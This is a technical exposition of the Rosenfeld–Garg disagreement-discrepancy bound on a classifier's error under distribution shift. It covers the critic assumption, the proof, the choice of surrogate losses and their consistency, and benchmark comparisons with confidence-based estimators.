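$$\epsilon_T(h) \leq \epsilon_S(h) + \max_{h' \in H} \Delta(h, h').$$

The assumption only has to hold for the particular model whose error we want to bound, which in practice is one found by gradient descent on the source data. The bound for that model still holds even if the assumption is false for other classifiers, including most of those in $H$.

For a neural network, Rosenfeld and Garg freeze the trained model and use linear classifiers as critics. These classifiers take as input either the network's features (the outputs of its last hidden layer) or its logits (the per-class scores that determine its predicted label). They cite earlier experiments suggesting that linear functions of such features can come very close to $y^*$, even under large shifts.

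Finding the best critic exactly is intractable even in this class. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic $c$ by gradient methods on a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in for the count of disagreements. The practical form of the assumption concerns the critic that this training produces:

$$\Delta(h, y^*) \leq \Delta(h, c).$$

Since $c$ belongs to $H$, its discrepancy can't exceed the maximum, so the practical form implies the ideal one. The reverse is only approximately true. Roughly, if the ideal form holds, then with high probability

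$$\Delta(h, y^*) \leq \Delta(h, c) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\min(n_S, n_T)}}\right) + \gamma,$$

where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of source and target inputs and $\gamma$ measures how loosely the surrogate follows the zero-one loss. More data shrink the square-root term but do not remove $\gamma$. Rosenfeld and Garg leave both terms out of their bound, on the grounds that it held in their experiments without them. This part of the premise therefore has only experimental support.

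According to *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), the success of the practical form depends on how expressive the critic class is, how good the surrogate is and how well the optimisation works. In the ideal form, only the first of these matters.

The closest earlier method, by Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), also used other classifiers as a proxy for the unknown target labels. According to Rosenfeld and Garg, it gives only an estimate, because the bounds it is based on cannot be computed in practice.

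### The main theorem

Suppose the practical assumption holds for $c$. Take $n_S$ labelled source inputs and $n_T$ unlabelled target inputs that played no part in training the model or the critic, and write hats for quantities measured on them. Then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\epsilon_T(h) \leq \hat\epsilon_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h, c) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4 n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\, n_S n_T}}.$$

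For the proof, begin with what the assumption gives for the true distributions:

$$\epsilon_T(h) \leq \epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_T(h, c) - \epsilon_S(h, c).$$

It remains to estimate the right-hand side from samples. Each source input $x_i$ with label $y_i$ contributes

$$r_{S,i} = \frac{1}{n_S}\Big(\mathbf{1}\{h(x_i) \neq y_i\} - \mathbf{1}\{h(x_i) \neq c(x_i)\}\Big).$$

This is $+1/n_S$ if the model is wrong and the critic agrees with it, $-1/n_S$ if the model is right and the critic disagrees with it, and 0 otherwise. Each target input contributes

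$$r_{T,i} = \frac{1}{n_T}\mathbf{1}\{h(x_i) \neq c(x_i)\},$$

which is $1/n_T$ or 0. All these contributions add up to $\hat\epsilon_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h, c)$, and their expected sum is the right-hand side we want.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent bounded variables falls below its expectation. The limit depends on the sum of the squared widths of their ranges. A source contribution has a range of width $2/n_S$ and a target contribution one of width $1/n_T$, so

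$$\Pr[\text{expectation} - \text{sum} \geq t] \leq \exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{n_S (2/n_S)^2 + n_T (1/n_T)^2}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{4/n_S + 1/n_T}\right).$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the square root in the theorem, which completes the proof.

The factor 4 arises because a source input can move the sum up or down, while a target input can only move it up. At $\delta = 0.01$, the sample correction is about 0.034 with 10,000 source and 10,000 target inputs. Lowering $\delta$ to one in a million raises it only to 0.059. A small target sample increases the correction much more. Some of the shifts that Rosenfeld and Garg tested have as few as 68 target inputs, and with 10,000 source inputs the correction is then about 0.19. Even unlimited source data would only reduce it to 0.18.

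These corrections are far smaller than the sampling term of the divergence bound, which was about 7 for linear classifiers on 1,600 features with 10,000 inputs per domain. That term had to cover every pair of classifiers in $H$. Here we fix the critic before looking at the held-out inputs, so we only estimate the averages for one pair, and the size of $H$ doesn't affect the corrections.

In practice Rosenfeld and Garg train several critics and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data. Choosing a classifier after looking at the data usually invalidates a simple Hoeffding argument, but here the reported bound is at least as high as the bound from any single candidate. It is therefore valid with probability $1 - \delta$ as long as at least one candidate satisfies the assumption.

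Suppose a model has a measured source error of 0.05, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of 10,000 source inputs and 30% of 10,000 target inputs. The bound is $0.05 + 0.28 + 0.034 = 0.364$, so the model should be right on at least 63% of target inputs. The 1% failure probability covers only the chance of drawing unrepresentative samples. If the critic assumption is false by a wide margin, the bound will fail on nearly every sample, and more data will make failure more likely.

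### The threshold example with a critic

In the threshold example, the best increasing-threshold critic has its threshold above 3 and a discrepancy of 0.5 with the model. The model makes no source errors, so the bound is also 0.5 if we ignore the sample correction. Under $g_1$, where the model is perfect, the bound is valid but loose. Under $g_0$, where the model is wrong on the whole target, the discrepancy between the model and the labelling function is 1. No threshold critic reaches a discrepancy that large, so the assumption is false, and the bound of 0.5 is below the true target error of 1.

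If we also allow intervals as critics, the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 agrees with the model on the whole source and disagrees with it on the whole target. The discrepancy and the bound both rise to 1. The bound is now valid under both labellings and exact under $g_0$, but it is vacuous because an error rate can never exceed 1.

| Critics allowed | A best critic | Bound | Valid under $g_1$ (true error 0)? | Valid under $g_0$ (true error 1)? |
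|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model itself | $h_{0.5}$ | 0 | Yes | No |
| Increasing thresholds | $h_{3.5}$ | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Thresholds and intervals | The interval from 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

### How much the assumption assumes

Apart from the sampling terms, the critic assumption is equivalent to the bound. Adding $\epsilon_S(h)$ to both sides of $\Delta(h, y^*) \leq \Delta(h, c)$ gives $\epsilon_T(h)$ on the left and the bound on the right.

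In a sense, the theorem assumes its conclusion, because accepting the assumption for a given shift means accepting that the target error is no higher than the computed number. The older bound had a similar weakness, since $\lambda$ was nearly equal to the target error whenever the measurable terms were small. Rosenfeld and Garg reply that a simple assumption is still useful in practice because people can judge in advance where it is likely to fail. The theorem replaces a question about unseen labels with the question of whether a critic trained to disagree with the classifier more on target data than on source data does so at least as much as the real labels do. That question is sometimes easier to answer, for instance when we know how the target data were produced.

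Equivalence also means that the only slack in the bound is the sample correction, which can mask a modest failure of the assumption. With 68 target inputs, the correction adds 0.19, so a critic whose discrepancy is 0.1 below the true one would still give a valid bound on most samples. A valid bound on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the assumption was true.

The ideal form holds if $y^*$ belongs to $H$, since $y^*$ is then one of the candidates in the maximum. The two domains needn't overlap or be close in any sense. But the search for the maximum also has to succeed. Suppose the critic class includes intervals and the truth is $g_0$, which labels both domains the same way as the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. If the training procedure stops at a threshold above 3, it still gives a bound of 0.5 for a model that is always wrong.

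If $y^*$ is merely close to some classifier in $H$, the ideal bound is nearly right. For any $g$ in $H$, two triangle inequalities give

$$\Delta(h, y^*) \leq \Delta(h, g) + \epsilon_S(g) + \epsilon_T(g).$$

The ideal bound can be too low by at most $\lambda$, which follows from choosing the $g$ with the smallest total error. If some linear critic has error 0.02 on the source and 0.05 on the target, the bound understates the target error by at most 0.07. In the threshold example under $g_0$, $\lambda$ was 0.5, and the bound is too low by exactly that amount. So $\lambda$ still matters after being dropped from the bound, but only as a limit on how far the bound can fall short. Even a labelling function that resembles nothing in $H$ satisfies the assumption if the model's error rises less from source to target than its disagreement with the best critic does.

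The choice of $H$ determines how conservative the bound is. Removing classifiers from $H$ can only lower the maximum, which tightens the bound, but more labelling functions then violate the assumption. If the model is the only critic, the bound equals the source error and the assumption is that the model does no worse on the target. If $H$ contains every possible function, the best critic disagrees with the model wherever an input is more common in the target than in the source, and its discrepancy is half the variation distance $d_1(S,T)$. This bound holds for any $y^*$. In the two-region example it is $0.048 + 0.40 = 0.448$, compared with a true error of 0.16, and when the domains share no inputs it is at least 1.

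Rosenfeld and Garg's two kinds of critic lie between these extremes. The logits are linear functions of the features, so every linear critic on the logits is also a linear critic on the features, and an exact search over the logits never gives a larger bound than one over the features. Rosenfeld and Garg expected the logits to be enough because trained networks tend to use few independent directions in feature space, often not many more than the number of classes. The logits gave tighter bounds that mostly stayed valid. When they instead used only the directions along which the features vary most, and kept fewer and fewer of them, the bounds kept shrinking and eventually became invalid on many shifts.

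### The argument that the true labels are not the worst case

Rosenfeld and Garg argue that $y^*$ should do less damage than a linear critic, partly because nobody chose $y^*$ to make the model fail. They train the critic after the model, solely to make the model fail, which gives the critic an advantage even if it comes from a small class.

The rest of the answer relies on simplicity, which Rosenfeld and Garg stated as a principle in their preprint but not in the published version. Suppose every reasonably simple labelling function that roughly fits the source labels implies that the model does well on the target. Then the model is more likely to do well than the true labelling function is to be very complex. The published version keeps a shorter form of this idea. If a simple critic has a large discrepancy, $y^*$ could plausibly be that critic, and if no simple labelling would produce a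 high error, we should expect a low one.

They illustrate this with a linear classifier that has to tell squares from circles in a plane. A straight line separates source points from target points perfectly, so the $H\Delta H$-divergence is at its maximum and the bound based on it is vacuous for every model. The critic's bound is pessimistic only when a simple boundary could fit the source and reverse the target labels. For one model, only a complicated boundary would do both, so the best linear critic has a discrepancy of about 0.5 and the bound on the error is about 0.5. For another model, a simple boundary does both. The critic finds it, and the bound correctly rises to 1.

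In a footnote they add that if the true labelling were the worst case, accuracy on the target would be exactly 0%, and ask when that ever happens. This is a good argument against bounds that allow for every conceivable labelling, but it gives less support to the critic assumption, which compares $y^*$ with the worst critic in a restricted class. In the threshold example, suppose $y^*$ agrees with the model on the source, labels $[2, 2.7]$ as 0 and labels the rest of the target as 1. The model's target accuracy is then 30%, far from zero, yet its error of 0.7 exceeds the bound of 0.5.

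A worst-case labelling can also leave the model with accuracy above 0%. In the two-region example, the labelling with the largest discrepancy contradicts the model on all of region B but nowhere on region A, so the model would still be right on half the target. Accuracies above zero are common, and they can occur even under labellings much worse than any a linear critic can imitate.

The claim about simplicity has more weight, but "simple" here means linear in features that the network learned from the source. A rule can be simple to a person even if no such critic can express it. Suppose that all the spam in the source advertises medicines, and that a filter's features record the vocabulary of medicine and little else. The target also contains messages asking for bank details. "Unwanted mail" is still a simple rule to a person, but the new messages have nearly the same features as ordinary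 mail. A critic that labels them spam must also label ordinary source mail spam. This raises its disagreement with the filter on the source, which cancels most of the increase in disagreement on the target. The discrepancy therefore stays small even though the filter lets the new spam through.

This failure can happen without anyone knowing about the filter. Whether it does depends on how much of the information needed to predict the target labels is already in the features, and Rosenfeld and Garg rely on earlier experiments to judge this. The simplicity argument is therefore an empirical generalisation about networks and the shifts they encounter. It makes the critic assumption reasonable for shifts like those already studied, but less reasonable when the target labels depend on distinctions that were never needed on the source.

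### Why an adversary undoes the argument

Rosenfeld and Garg's tests include tissue images from hospitals that supplied no training data, and satellite images from later years. Whatever changed those images had no access to the model and was not aimed at making it fail, so the model's error is a by-product of the change. The critic is trained specifically to disagree with the model, so it is reasonable to expect its disagreement to be at least as large as the model's error.

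With an adversary there are two searches, and the wider one wins. Let $G$ be the set of labelling functions that the adversary could choose. Apart from sampling error, the bound is valid against all of them only if

$$\sup_{g \in G} \Delta(h, g) \leq \Delta(h, c).$$

If $G$ lies inside $H$ and we find the best critic, this holds, and we need no argument about anyone's intentions.

On the grid from the impossibility theorems, no threshold critic has a discrepancy above 0.001, so the bound is 0.001 even when an adversary's labels make the true error 1. A bound that low is sensible for a natural labelling, since labels rarely flip at every step between neighbouring points. But the adversary chose a complex labelling deliberately, so past experience of simple labellings does not protect against it.

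An adversary can break the bound without changing any labels. Suppose that the features reveal only which of several regions an input comes from, and that the model is wrong on 5% of the source inputs in each region. The adversary then builds a target only from inputs the model gets wrong, in the same regional proportions as the source. Every label is correct and covariate shift holds. No critic that uses these features can disagree with the model more on the target than on the source, so the bound on target error is 5%, but the actual error is 100%. To answer the question in the footnote, this happens when someone selects inputs by the model's mistakes.

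The other side of the inequality can also be attacked. Rosenfeld and Garg warn that the critic assumption is less likely to hold when training penalises features that distinguish source from target, because the penalty also keeps every critic's discrepancy small. Marchant and colleagues altered target images to widen the gap between the bound and the true error, and report that the assumption does not always hold in such experiments.

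## How the critic is trained, and how its loss can understate disagreement

The bound uses the critic that training finds, so it can fail even without an adversary if the critic class contains a good enough critic but training misses it. The hardest part of training is choosing a loss that rewards disagreement when there are more than two classes.

### The training procedure

Rosenfeld and Garg start from a trained model $h$ with $K$ classes and proceed as follows.

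1. Freeze the model and record its prediction $y = h(x)$ for every source and target input. The critic should match these predictions on the source and avoid them on the target. The correct source labels play no part until the last step.
2. Add a new linear layer on top of the model's features or logits. It outputs a score $s_c$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_c = e^{s_c} / \sum_{j} e^{s_j}$. The critic's label is the class with the highest score. With ten classes, a critic on the logits has only 110 adjustable numbers.
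3. Adjust the new layer by gradient descent to minimise

$$\frac{1}{m_S}\sum_{x \in \text{source}} -\log p_{h(x)}(x) \;+\; \frac{1}{m_T}\sum_{x \in \text{target}} \ell_{\text{dis}}(x),$$

   where $m_S$ and $m_T$ are the numbers of training inputs from each domain.

4. Repeat with several initialisations and hyperparameters, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
5. Measure the model's source error and the critic's discrepancy on held-out data, and add the sample correction.

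The first term of the objective is cross-entropy, which is low when the critic gives the model's label a high probability. The second is a disagreement loss, which should be low when the critic predicts a different label. Each term is an average over its own domain, so the two have equal weight regardless of sample size, as in the discrepancy. In one set of experiments using this method, Marchant and colleagues trained 30 critics in parallel from random initializations, for 100 passes over the data.

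### A weak critic makes the bound look better

Poor optimisation of the critic produces a low error bound, which can be mistaken for a good result, whereas in ordinary training it produces a high error.

In the earlier example, the model had source error 0.05, and the critic disagreed with it on 2% of the source and 30% of the target. With 10,000 held-out inputs from each domain, the bound was 0.364. If we had stopped training the critic early, when it disagreed with the model on 1% of the source and 12% of the target, the bound would have been $0.05 + 0.11 + 0.034 = 0.194$. If the true target error is 0.30, the first bound is valid and the second is not, although the model, the data and the critic class are the same.

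In the extreme case, the critic copies the model, and the bound falls to the source error plus the sample correction. This copy is easy to find, because a layer that passes the logits through unchanged gives the same predictions as the model.

Apart from sampling noise, training can only understate the maximum discrepancy over the critic class, because no critic in the class can exceed it. For a fixed class, we can therefore compare training methods without target labels, and the better method is the one that reaches the larger discrepancy on held-out data. Marchant and colleagues compare losses this way.

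### Three disagreement losses

With two classes, a critic that disagrees with the model must predict the other class, so we can flip the model's predicted label and train the critic with cross-entropy. With $K > 2$ classes, the critic can disagree in $K - 1$ ways, and the choice of loss is less obvious.

To train the critic to disagree with the model, Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka reversed the sign of the cross-entropy and minimised $\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the critic gives the model's label. This loss has no lower limit, so a few extreme inputs can dominate it. Suppose one critic gives the model's label a probability of $e^{-1000}$ on one target input in a hundred and nearly 1 on the rest. Its average loss is about $-10$. A second critic gives the model's label a probability of 0.01 on every input, for an average loss of about $-4.6$. The first critic has the lower loss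 but disagrees with the model on only 1% of the target inputs, while the second disagrees on all of them. Rosenfeld and Garg found that this loss led to much smaller discrepancies than the alternatives they tried.

They proposed what we can call the averaging loss:

$$\ell_{\text{avg}} = \log\Big(1 + \exp\Big(s_y - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \neq y} s_c\Big)\Big).$$

The disagreement loss falls as the critic's score for the model's label, $s_y$, drops below the average of its other scores. This is stricter than necessary, since the critic already disagrees if any other score is higher than $s_y$. But the loss is convex in the scores, so for a linear critic the whole objective is convex and gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

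Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, needed a disagreement loss for a different purpose, a statistical test that warns when a shift may harm a deployed model. Their uniform loss is

$$\ell_{\text{uni}} = -\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \neq y}\log p_c.$$

This is the cross-entropy between the critic's probabilities and a uniform distribution over every class except the model's. It is lowest when the critic gives all the other classes equal probability, so it penalises a critic for being confident in any one of them.

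The loss that Marchant and colleagues proposed in 2025 depends only on the probability of the model's label:

$$\ell_{\text{comp}} = -\log(1 - p_y).$$

We can call it the complement loss. It places no condition on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

On a target input with ten possible classes, one critic might give 99% to a class other than the model's and spread the last 1% evenly over the other nine, so it disagrees with the model. A second critic might give 20% to the model's label and 8.9% to each other class, so it agrees.

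| Loss | Critic that disagrees | Critic that agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.39 | 1.18 |
| Uniform | 6.05 | 2.42 |
| Complement | 0.001 | 0.22 |

Lower values are better, so the uniform loss ranks the two critics in the wrong order. With only two classes, the three formulas are identical.

### Bayes consistency

Gradient descent minimises the surrogate objective, but the bound requires the largest discrepancy. A surrogate is Bayes consistent if, for every source and target distribution, the discrepancy approaches its maximum along any sequence of critics whose surrogate objective approaches its minimum. The critics here can be any measurable functions. Marchant and colleagues proved that the averaging and uniform losses, each combined with cross-entropy on the source, are not Bayes consistent when there are more than two classes.

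Standard consistency theory covers an average loss over one distribution, but the discrepancy is a difference between averages over two. The proof handles this by weighting the two losses at each input by the distributions' densities at that input. Since the critic can be any function, we can then choose its best output separately for each input.

Let $r$ be the ratio of source density to target density at an input, which is the inverse of the importance weight $w(x)$. If the critic disagrees with the model at this input, the discrepancy increases by the target density minus the source density, or $1 - r$ per unit of target density. The best critic therefore disagrees where $r < 1$ and agrees where $r > 1$.

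The surrogate objective at the same input, again per unit of target density, is

$$-r\log p_y + \ell_{\text{dis}}.$$

For the averaging loss, the minimum gives every class other than $y$ the same score. Let $b = p_y / p_c$ be the ratio between the probability of the model's label and that of any other class, so that the critic agrees when $b > 1$. The objective becomes

$$r\log\frac{b + K - 1}{b} + \log(1 + b),$$

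and its derivative at $b = 1$ is

$$\frac{1}{2} - r\,\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

If this is negative, the objective is still decreasing at $b = 1$, so the minimum lies above 1 and the critic agrees with the model. That happens when $r > K/(2K-2)$, which is about 0.56 for ten classes. So with ten classes and $r$ between 0.56 and 1, the critic that minimises the surrogate agrees with the model where it should disagree.

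For the uniform loss, the minimum is at

$$p_y = \frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad p_c = \frac{1}{(K-1)(1+r)} \text{ for every other class } c.$$

The model's label has the highest probability when $r > 1/(K-1)$, which is about 0.11 for ten classes. So the critic agrees with the model even at inputs that are eight times as common in the target as in the source.

In region B of the two-region example, $r = 0.2$. With the averaging loss, the critic disagrees with the classifier throughout B, which gives a bound of 0.448, the same as the best unrestricted critic gives. With the uniform loss, the critic disagrees nowhere, so the bound drops to the source error of 0.048, below the true target error of 0.16.

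These mistakes occur only where the domains overlap, because $r = 0$ for any input the source never produces, and all three losses then favour disagreement. Where the critic wrongly agrees, the discrepancy falls short by $1 - r$ per unit of target density. With ten classes, the total shortfall is therefore at most 0.44 for the averaging loss and 0.89 for the uniform loss, and more data does not reduce this shortfall.

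### The effect of the scale factors

The value 0.56 is for the averaging loss as written above. In their own definition, Rosenfeld and Garg divide it by $\log 2$ (about 0.69), so that it is at least 1 whenever the critic agrees with the model. This gives the target term 1.44 times as much weight and moves the switch to

$$r = \frac{K}{2(K-1)\log 2},$$

which is about 0.80 for ten classes. The range of inputs where the critic wrongly agrees is less than half as wide.

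With three classes, however, the switch is at 1.08, and with two it is at 1.44. The critic then makes the opposite mistake by disagreeing at some inputs that are more common in the source. No whole number of classes puts the switch at exactly 1, so the scaled loss is not consistent either.

Rosenfeld and Garg also defined the cross-entropy term with a factor of $1/\log K$, but they dropped it in practice because doing so often gave a larger discrepancy. They explained that a model already fitted to the source makes confident predictions there, so the terms need no rebalancing. The calculation at a single input suggests another reason. With both factors and ten classes, the switch is at $r = 1.85$, so the critic would disagree even at inputs almost twice as common in the source as in the target.

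A milder version of the two-region example shows how much these details matter. Let region B hold 30% of the source and 50% of the target, so that $r = 0.6$ in B and $r = 1.4$ in A. The model again errs on 2% of A and 30% of B. Its source error is 0.104 and its target error is 0.16. With ten classes and no restriction on the critic, the losses give these results:

| Objective | Switches at $r$ | Critic disagrees in | Discrepancy | Bound | Valid? |
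|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True discrepancy | 1 | B | 0.20 | 0.304 | Yes |
| Averaging, no factors | 0.56 | Neither region | 0 | 0.104 | No |
| Averaging, divided by $\log 2$ | 0.80 | B | 0.20 | 0.304 | Yes |
| Averaging, both factors | 1.85 | Both regions | 0 | 0.104 | No |
| Uniform | 0.11 | Neither region | 0 | 0.104 | No |

Whether the bound is valid here therefore depends on a constant that looks like a convention. Marchant and colleagues suggest that inconsistent losses may explain the training instabilities that other researchers have reported. *ODD* reports one such instability, in which critics began to disagree with the model on the source as the two domains overlapped more. The unscaled averaging loss errs towards too much agreement, so its inconsistency would not by itself produce this pattern. The scaled loss with two or three classes could.

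### Why the complement loss switches at 1, and when it does not

With the complement loss, the objective at one input is

$$-r\log p_y - \log(1 - p_y).$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $p_y = r/(1+r)$, which crosses 1/2 at $r = 1$. If all the remaining probability goes to one other class, the critic disagrees when $p_y < 1/2$ and agrees when $p_y > 1/2$, so it switches at $r = 1$, as the true optimum does.

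But the complement loss does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Spreading it evenly gives the minimum of the uniform loss, which switches at $1/(K-1)$. In region B of the last example, $p_y = 0.6/1.6 = 0.375$. A critic that puts the other 0.625 on one class disagrees with the model, while one that gives 0.069 to each of the nine other classes agrees with it. Both minimise the loss exactly, but the first has a discrepancy of 0.20 and the second has 0.

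The evenly spread critic is a counterexample to the theorem, as stated by Marchant and colleagues, that the complement loss with cross-entropy is Bayes consistent for any number of classes. Their proof assumes that a critic that agrees with the model gives the model's label a probability above 1/2, but with more than two classes, the top class can have a much lower probability. The complement loss still has a weaker property than Bayes consistency, in that the correct critic is always among its minimisers. The other two losses exclude the correct critic over a range of $r$.

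A small change to how we read the critic's output would close the gap. After training, the critic would keep the model's label where $p_y \geq 1/2$ and otherwise predict the most probable other class. This is still a fixed classifier that we can run on any input, so the main theorem applies to it. At the minimum of the loss, it disagrees with the model exactly when $r < 1$. A critic trained with the uniform loss would also switch at $r = 1$ under this rule, because the minimum of that loss has the same $p_y$.

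### Linear critics and finite data

Even a correct consistency theorem would guarantee little about an actual critic, because it assumes perfect optimisation, unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. Real critics are linear and trained on finite samples. A linear critic's output can't be set independently at each input, so the argument above no longer applies.

Suppose there are two classes, so the three losses coincide, and the critic takes a single feature $z$ as input. The model predicts the same label everywhere. In the source, 90% of inputs are at $z = 0$ and 10% are at $z = 20$. All target inputs are at $z = 1$. The best linear critic disagrees with the model whenever $z > 0.5$. It therefore disagrees on all of the target and 10% of the source, which gives a discrepancy of $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$.

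Minimising the surrogate exactly, with unlimited data, gives a different critic. Its score for the model's label minus its score for the other label is about $0.060z - 0.085$, which is positive only at $z = 20$. This critic disagrees with the model on all of the target and 90% of the source, so its discrepancy is 0.1. The distant source cluster has too much influence because the cross-entropy grows as a point lies further on the wrong side of the boundary, while the discrepancy counts every disagreement equally.

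If the best linear critic is also the true labelling, the model's source error is 0.10 and its target error is 1. Without the sample correction, the bound is 0.20. The ideal form of the critic assumption holds, but the practical form fails by 0.8.

A stronger property, $H$-consistency, compares the trained critic with the best one in its class. Marchant and colleagues set it aside because existing results mostly cover simple classes, such as linear models and one-layer networks, rather than the deep networks used in practice. That reason is weaker here because the critics in this bound are linear. But a result for linear critics would still have to handle the difference between two distributions, and there are also no bounds on the error from finite samples.

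### Which loss finds more disagreement in practice

Theory doesn't settle which loss to use, so the choice depends on experiments. Marchant and colleagues reran Rosenfeld and Garg's code on 11 image datasets, with models trained either in the ordinary way or by one of four methods that also use unlabelled target data. For each of 130 combinations of shift and model, they trained linear critics on the logits with the averaging loss and with the complement loss. The complement loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the sizes of the differences as well as their signs, gave $p = 1.8 \times 10^{-11}$.

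This is good evidence that the averaging loss often misses disagreement that a linear critic could express. We can't tell how much disagreement both losses miss, because nobody can compute the true maximum and each result was compared only with the larger of the two. In the other fifth of cases, the complement loss found less disagreement than the averaging loss. The comparison did not include the uniform loss.

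An earlier experiment points the other way. The complement loss is closely related to one from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, who trained pairs of models to agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere, so that the second model would learn different features from the first. For a first model with probability $q$ on its predicted label and a second with probability $p$ on the same label, their loss is

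$$-\log\big(q(1-p) + (1-q)p\big).$$

If we treat the first model's prediction as certain, then $q = 1$ and this is the complement loss. In 2023, Rosenfeld and Garg compared the complement loss with their own averaging loss, using the same random seeds and hyperparameters. The averaging loss gave a slightly larger discrepancy on average, and the difference on held-out data was statistically significant ($p = 0.009$). They also noted that the complement loss reached very high discrepancies on some shifts.

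They also objected on theoretical grounds that the complement loss is neither convex in the scores nor an upper bound on the number of agreements. For example, a critic that agrees with the model at $p_y = 0.2$ counts as one agreement but has a loss of only 0.22. Without convexity, different starting points can lead to different critics, so the number of initialisations matters more.

The two results are hard to reconcile, because the formulas are algebraically identical and the datasets largely overlap. Part of the difference could arise because one experiment compared averages and the other mainly compared individual cases. Numerical details could also contribute, since Marchant and colleagues computed their losses in logarithmic form to keep them stable when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. No one has tested either explanation.

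The complement loss also did better with a different kind of critic, boosted decision trees. Marchant and colleagues used it in Ginsberg and colleagues' shift test on heart disease records with five severity levels. With only 10 target records, the area under the ROC curve (the chance that the test gives a shifted sample a higher score than an unshifted one) was 0.908 with the complement loss and 0.821 with the uniform loss. With 50 records, the area was close to 1 for both losses.

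To compute a bound, we can train critics with each loss and keep the largest held-out discrepancy, just as we do with different initialisations. Rosenfeld and Garg suggest a similar approach that uses one part of the held-out data to pick the critic and another to measure its discrepancy. Training the extra critics takes little compute because each is only a linear layer.

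## How the bound holds on natural shifts, and what tightening it costs

The critic assumption concerns target labels that the user of a bound does not have, so evidence for it has to come from benchmarks, where researchers hold back the labels, compute the bound, and then count the model's mistakes. On ordinary image benchmarks, the original bound was nearly always valid but usually far above the true error. Several methods can lower it, each relying on a further assumption.

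### The 2023 experiments

Rosenfeld and Garg ran their tests in 2023 on 11 image datasets. Some shifts were artificial, such as frost or pixelation added to small photographs. In others, the target images came from new hospitals, later years or a repeat collection of the same kind of data. Some targets had a different style (sketches instead of photographs, or photographs instead of computer renderings), and some had the same broad categories but different subtypes within them. The models were ResNets and DenseNets, two families of image network from the mid-2010s. Some trained only on source data, while others also used unlabelled target inputs. The results below exclude models trained to make source and target features look alike, because the critic assumption is less plausible for them.

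Coverage is the share of tested shifts on which a bound is valid. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and the true target error. With $\delta = 0.01$, the preprint of June 2023 gives these results, alongside four estimators treated as if they were bounds:

| Method | Coverage | Mean absolute error | Average shortfall when too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.122 | 0.106 | 0.118 |
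| Difference of confidences | 0.167 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | 0.300 | 0.067 | 0.084 |
| Confidence optimal transport (COT) | 0.256 | 0.069 | 0.085 |
| Critic on features | 1.000 | 0.281 | none |
| Critic on logits | 0.989 | 0.150 | 0.001 |
| Critic on logits, no sample correction | 0.756 | 0.083 | 0.072 |

The coverage figures are fractions of 90 cases. The logit bound was too low in one case, by about a tenth of a percentage point. A rerun in *ODD* (2025) gave almost the same results, with coverage of 1.000 for features and 0.989 for logits, and mean absolute errors of 0.284 and 0.153 respectively.

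Validity came with a loose bound. The feature bound was on average 28 percentage points too high, so a model with a true error of 0.20 would typically get a bound near 0.48. The preprint's abstract describes the method's average accuracy as comparable to that of competitive estimators, and the published abstract adds that it is "not better". Even "not better" understates the logit bound's inaccuracy, since its mean absolute error is more than twice that of ATC.

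About two-thirds of the logit bound's excess over the true error comes from the correction for small samples. With the correction, the bound exceeded the true error by 0.150 on average. Without it, the average excess works out to about 0.05, with 68 bounds too high and 22 too low.

### Estimators that use confidence or agreement

The four estimators in the table all start from a model's confidence, the probability it gives to its predicted label.

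- Average confidence takes the mean confidence on the target as the predicted accuracy.
- Difference of confidences starts from the source error and adds the fall in mean confidence from source to target.
- ATC picks a threshold so that the share of source inputs below it equals the source error. The share of target inputs below the same threshold is then the predicted target error.
- COT pairs the model's probabilities on target inputs with labels from the source, so that the average distance within a pair is as small as possible. The larger the remaining distance, the higher the predicted error.

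For example, suppose a model is wrong on 10% of source inputs, and its confidence is below 0.62 on 10% of source inputs. If its confidence is below 0.62 on 25% of target inputs, ATC predicts a target error of 25%.

Agreement-on-the-line, which Baek and colleagues proposed in 2022, compares many networks instead. Across networks, target accuracy often rises with source accuracy along a straight line when both axes are suitably scaled. When it does, the rates at which pairs of networks agree on source and target data tend to follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so we can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to predict a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy. However, these networks are all trained to be accurate, whereas a critic is trained to disagree, so the method misses mistakes that all the networks share.

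The threshold example shows what these methods assume. Suppose the model's confidence grows with distance from its threshold at 0.5, as in logistic regression. The model makes no source errors, so ATC sets its confidence threshold below the confidence of every source input. Every target input is further from 0.5 than any source input, so ATC predicts an error of 0. Classifiers with other thresholds that fit the source also predict 1 on the whole target, so they agree perfectly with the model, which also suggests an error of 0. This estimate is correct under $g_1$, which labels the target 1, but the actual error is 1 under $g_0$, which labels it 0.

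An estimator with no bias would still be too low about half the time. ATC had the smallest mean absolute error in the table, yet its estimates were too low in 70% of cases, by more than 8 points on average.

Rosenfeld and Garg tried adding a safety margin to an estimator, choosing the margin on all datasets but one and testing it on the one left out. With a margin meant to give 95% coverage, ATC reached 94.4% and had the same mean absolute error as the logit bound, 0.150. Their coverage differed by only four of the 90 cases, but when the adjusted ATC estimate was too low, it was too low by almost 9 points on average. Aiming for 99% coverage raised ATC's mean absolute error to 0.309 and still gave only 97.8%. The margin also requires labelled targets from other shifts, and it protects the user only if the next shift resembles them.

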